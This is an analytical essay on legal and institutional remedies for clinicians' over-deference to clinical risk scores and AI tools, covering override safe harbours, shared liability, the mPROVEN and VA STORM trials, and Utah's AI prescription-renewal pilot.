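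### Safe harbours for reasonable overrides

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. A safe harbour for overrides might protect a clinician who had examined the patient, considered the recommendation and recorded at the time a plausible reason for rejecting it. The opioid prescriber, for example, could write down why his patient's score was misleading.

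This would lower *O*, the penalty he faces if harm follows an override. The penalty would only have to fall far enough that keeping the dose was no longer the riskier choice for him.

With a safe harbour, a careless doctor could write a convincing note and leave an injured patient without compensation. Requiring the override to be reasonable deals with this, but a reasonable override already meets the standard of care, so the doctor should win a negligence case anyway. If a jury decides what was reasonable after a long trial, the safe harbour adds almost nothing.

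To make a difference, a state malpractice rule would have to change court procedure. For example, it could let a judge dismiss a claim early unless the patient had evidence that the doctor's recorded reason for disagreeing with the score was false, or that no competent clinician would have accepted that reason. The hospital could remain liable for the patient's injury even when the doctor was not, which would address some of the concern about compensation. The rule still wouldn't bind the DEA, and the state's medical board would need a matching rule.

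### Sharing liability with hospitals and vendors

The British mock consultations described earlier were part of the Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) project. Lawton and colleagues compared six arrangements, from a consultation without AI to one in which a chatbot had already spoken to the patient. Clinicians generally preferred a tool that showed relevant information, such as the risk of uterine rupture, without recommending a treatment.

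The project recommends that AI tools provide only information until lawmakers reform product liability. Its main reason is that a clinician who rejects an explicit recommendation has to justify doing so if the patient comes to harm. One doctor in the diabetes consultations "did feel slightly under pressure" to start insulin, and thought he would otherwise have continued with changes to the patient's lifestyle. The project also recommends that official guidance state that clinicians need not defer to an AI as they might to a senior colleague.

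Information can still push a clinician towards one choice. NarxCare doesn't recommend cutting a dose, but an Overdose Risk Score of 600 has much the same effect. An information-only tool would be more balanced if it showed the chance of harm from a lower dose beside the chance of an overdose. That would require data on what happened to patients after their doses fell, which pharmacy records alone can't provide.

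For the longer term, Lawton and colleagues propose "Clinician responsibility plus", under which clinicians would share liability with those who design, develop, produce and deploy the software. This is meant to put pressure on the organisations that can fix a system. The EU revised its product liability directive in 2024, but the reform doesn't apply in Britain.

Shared liability is fairer, but it could make deference more common. If a doctor follows bad advice and the patient is harmed, the vendor is partly at fault and can pay part of the damages, but a doctor who rejects good advice still takes the blame. Sharing liability would therefore lower *F*, the penalty for harm after following the software, more than *O*, the penalty for harm after overriding it, and so strengthen the incentive to defer. Lawmakers could avoid this by combining shared liability with a safe harbour, or by making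 hospitals share the cost of reasonable overrides as well. Vendors may object that greater liability will raise prices or keep useful tools off the market.

### Limits on how officials use prescribing data

Changes to malpractice law would not change *R*, the expected cost of official scrutiny. One proposal for reducing it is to require investigators to get a warrant before searching a prescription drug monitoring program. As the New Hampshire case showed, a state can't guarantee this protection alone, so Congress or the Supreme Court would have to change the federal rule.

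The objection is that investigators often first learn of a pill mill from prescribing data. If they need good evidence before they can look, some of these clinics will stay open longer. A compromise would be to let analysts search records with names removed and require a court order to identify a doctor or patient. That would protect privacy, but a pain specialist's unusual totals would still stand out, and a judge might treat them as sufficient grounds for the order.

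Courts and licensing boards could also limit what a clinical score can be used to prove. They might admit a score to show what the doctor saw, but not to show that the patient was in danger, unless an expert could explain how well it predicts overdoses in similar patients. Prosecutors would still have better evidence, such as failed drug tests or a warning that a patient was selling her pills. Jurors may not keep the two uses of a score apart, but excluding it completely would hide part of what the doctor knew and could hurt a doctor who wanted to rely on a low score in his defence. The effect might be small, since neither of the recent criminal appeals described earlier depended on a score.

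The invented patient would probably benefit more from protection for doctors who accept patients already taking opioids. Regulators could exclude these patients' doses from a doctor's ranking for a year if the doctor examined them and recorded a treatment plan. A dishonest doctor might claim to have inherited all his patients, but the monitoring database would show whether another doctor had prescribed for them before.

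The interviews in West Virginia suggest that an exemption on paper may not be enough. An official letter confirming the protection might reassure the doctors who receive these patients, since the overdose letters in California changed prescribing. But those letters urged caution, and a letter encouraging doctors to continue treatment might not work as well.

### Overriding a score with a supervisor's approval

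Clinicians may be able to disagree selectively with scores without having complete freedom to override them. Some evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

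For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong data about some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Despite the approval rule, workers overrode 34 percent of all mandatory-investigation labels and 43 percent of those assigned by mistake.

The workers were better at noticing risk that the tool had missed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The call workers had therefore found families who needed help, and had not just reproduced the corrected formula.

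The workers still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases. A label was "wrong" if correct data would have produced a lower score, which doesn't mean the child was safe. The study looked back at past decisions and had no comparison group of workers who could override without approval, so we don't know how many more errors workers would have rejected on their own.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The approval rule may have helped too, because a supervisor who signs off on an override shares responsibility for it. Whether that helps depends on the supervisor, as the Nevada nurse who questioned a sepsis protocol found.

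### The mPROVEN trial of written reasons

A milder form of friction is to ask for a written reason. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, describe a trial across 181 primary care practices in Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland. A machine-learning model uses patients' health records to estimate their risk of an opioid overdose over the next three months. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one of three arms:

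- usual care
- a flag in the patient's chart if the model rates her risk as elevated
- the flag together with prompts about what the clinician prescribes

One prompt lets clinicians order naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The others prompt them for a brief reason when they start an opioid for a patient who hasn't had one in the past year, order more than 50 MME a day, or combine opioids with benzodiazepines. Clinicians can dismiss a prompt, and a written reason silences it for three months. The alerts also link to a short document that gives the model's misclassification rates and main limitations, a practical way to make error rates visible.

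The design resembles the risk-score trial suggested earlier. Comparing the first two arms will show what happens when clinicians see a risk flag, and comparing the second and third will show what the prompts add. The researchers enrolled the 798 patients for the main analysis between March and May 2025 and expect results by mid-2027.

The main outcome can't show whether a clinician was right to disagree. Each patient gets one point for having naloxone, one for an average dose below 50 MME a day, and one for not combining opioids with benzodiazepines. Cutting a stable patient's dose from 95 to 45 MME a day would add a point even if it left her in severe pain, and stopping her opioids altogether would guarantee two of the three points. The secondary outcomes include emergency and hospital visits, which may reveal some harm, but not pain.

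The prompts also make prescribing more work than cutting a dose, because they request reasons only for prescribing. Adding a prompt when a long-standing dose falls sharply would correct this, and would make the prescriber in the invented case explain a decision he privately thinks is wrong. But clinicians might come to resent another alert and type whatever makes it go away.

### Team reviews at the Veterans Health Administration

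The Veterans Health Administration has tried sharing the decision among several people. In March 2018 it told its medical centres to set up teams of people from different specialties to review every opioid patient whom its risk model, STORM, rated "very high" risk. Each team considered the patient's prescriptions and other risks, such as mental illness, and whether treatment should change.

At first the rating covered the 1 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk of an overdose or suicide-related event. The agency then extended it to the top 5 percent, at some of its 140 centres in February 2019 and at the rest that August. It chose at random which centres went first. In this stepped-wedge trial, researchers compared 44,042 patients in the newly covered range according to whether their centre had yet made the change.

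After statistical adjustment, patients at centres with the wider mandate had 22 percent lower odds of dying within 127 days, with a plausible range of 6 to 35 percent. This is impressive for an administrative change, but the result depends on the adjustment. The unadjusted death rates were nearly the same, at 6.9 percent with the wider mandate and 6.7 percent without it. Adjustment is normal in this kind of trial because more patients join the treatment group over time. The researchers also added deaths as an outcome after the trial had started, and they found no significant change in the original outcomes, which included overdoses, falls and suicide-related events.

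It is also unclear how the mandate could have saved so many lives. Teams reviewed 29.8 percent of patients under the wider mandate and 4.2 percent otherwise. If the reviews alone caused the fall in deaths, and the extra patients reviewed were at average risk, the reviews would have had to prevent about 80 percent of deaths among those extra patients, which is hard to believe. The "very high" label may have changed care in other ways, or the true effect may be smaller than estimated.

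The same mandate may have harmed other patients. A second analysis of the trial covered 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Their odds of dying within 90 days were 74 percent higher under the wider mandate, with a plausible range of 6 to 187 percent. Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none afterwards, the odds were almost six times as high. That estimate is very imprecise, and the comparison may be unreliable because the mandate could have changed which patients lost their prescriptions. Rastegar, a physician who reviewed the findings, suggests that rapid tapering and a shortage of support for these patients may have contributed to the deaths.

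A team can protect a prescriber who wants to keep a dose, because colleagues have examined the case and can support the decision. But the trial didn't measure how often teams disagreed with the model. The reviews also took a lot of staff time, and extending them strained many centres.

According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, the agency also tested pressure on its centres by telling a randomly chosen half that completing too few reviews would bring extra support and oversight. A target for reviews is much safer than a target for agreement, like the one reported at naviHealth, because a team can complete a review and leave the prescription unchanged.

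### Price's case for tools that work without constant oversight

All of these remedies try to improve the clinician's review. Price argues that regulators should also prepare for tools that don't depend on it. As The Regulatory Review summarises his long-term proposal, the FDA and groups such as the Coalition for Health AI would evaluate how tools perform with minimal clinician oversight, as they might be used in a place with few specialists. Once a tool was on the market, experts would audit random samples of its work.

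Testing a tool this way would be useful even if clinicians still checked its output. Regulators would learn how often the tool is wrong when nobody corrects it, and the results would help hospitals decide when clinicians should defer to it.

A tool can pass its tests and then fail at a hospital with different patients or equipment. Random audits may not reveal the failure quickly. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a check of 500 outputs has about a 61 percent chance of finding no dangerous ones (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Auditors would also need to investigate bad outcomes and patients' complaints.

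The proposal suits some decisions better than others. Changing a long-term opioid dose depends on the patient's pain and preferences, and on facts that may not be in any database. Renewing a blood pressure drug that a patient has taken for years without trouble usually requires much less judgment.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a Utah pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. The software checks the patient's prescription history and asks her clinical questions (Nolan, 2026). If it approves the renewal, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

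The state allows the software to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The software can't renew pain drugs, ADHD drugs or injections. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, and it can escalate cases automatically. IT Brief UK reports that once the software passes the initial phase for a category of drugs, no clinician reviews those renewals.

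*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that Utah also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its contract, which includes safety and privacy protections. This gives Doctronic a kind of safe harbour from state discipline that the opioid prescriber lacks. The agreement wouldn't by itself stop an injured patient from suing the company. If no doctor had reviewed the renewal, Doctronic couldn't argue, as HeartWise did in Alabama, that a clinician made the final decision. The patient might also try to sue the doctor who first prescribed the drug, though that doctor would have had no say in the renewal.

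In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board demanded an immediate shutdown of the automated refill pilot, warning that it bypasses important safeguards, but state officials kept it running, according to Medical Economics (2026). In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the software should need access to the health record kept by a patient's ordinary doctor. That record might show a new diagnosis or test result that the patient forgot to mention. Doctronic, as quoted by Medical Economics, argues that people who can't get a timely refill go without their medication, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack for someone with high blood pressure. For those patients, it is fair to compare an automated refill with a missed renewal, since they can't get a careful review by a doctor in time.

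Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results, which cover only the phase in which doctors check the software. The software recommended renewing the prescription in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91 percent of the time. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic.

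If those rates held for 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals and physicians would dispute about 65 of them. Without a review, those 65 prescriptions would go to the pharmacy. Some of the disagreements may be trivial, and the physicians may be wrong in others, so we can't tell from the agreement rate how many patients would be in danger. The rate could also overstate the software's accuracy if the physicians saw its answer before forming their own. Utah has begun an independent review. It would be most informative if its physicians judged each request without seeing the software's recommendation and then checked what happened to the patients.
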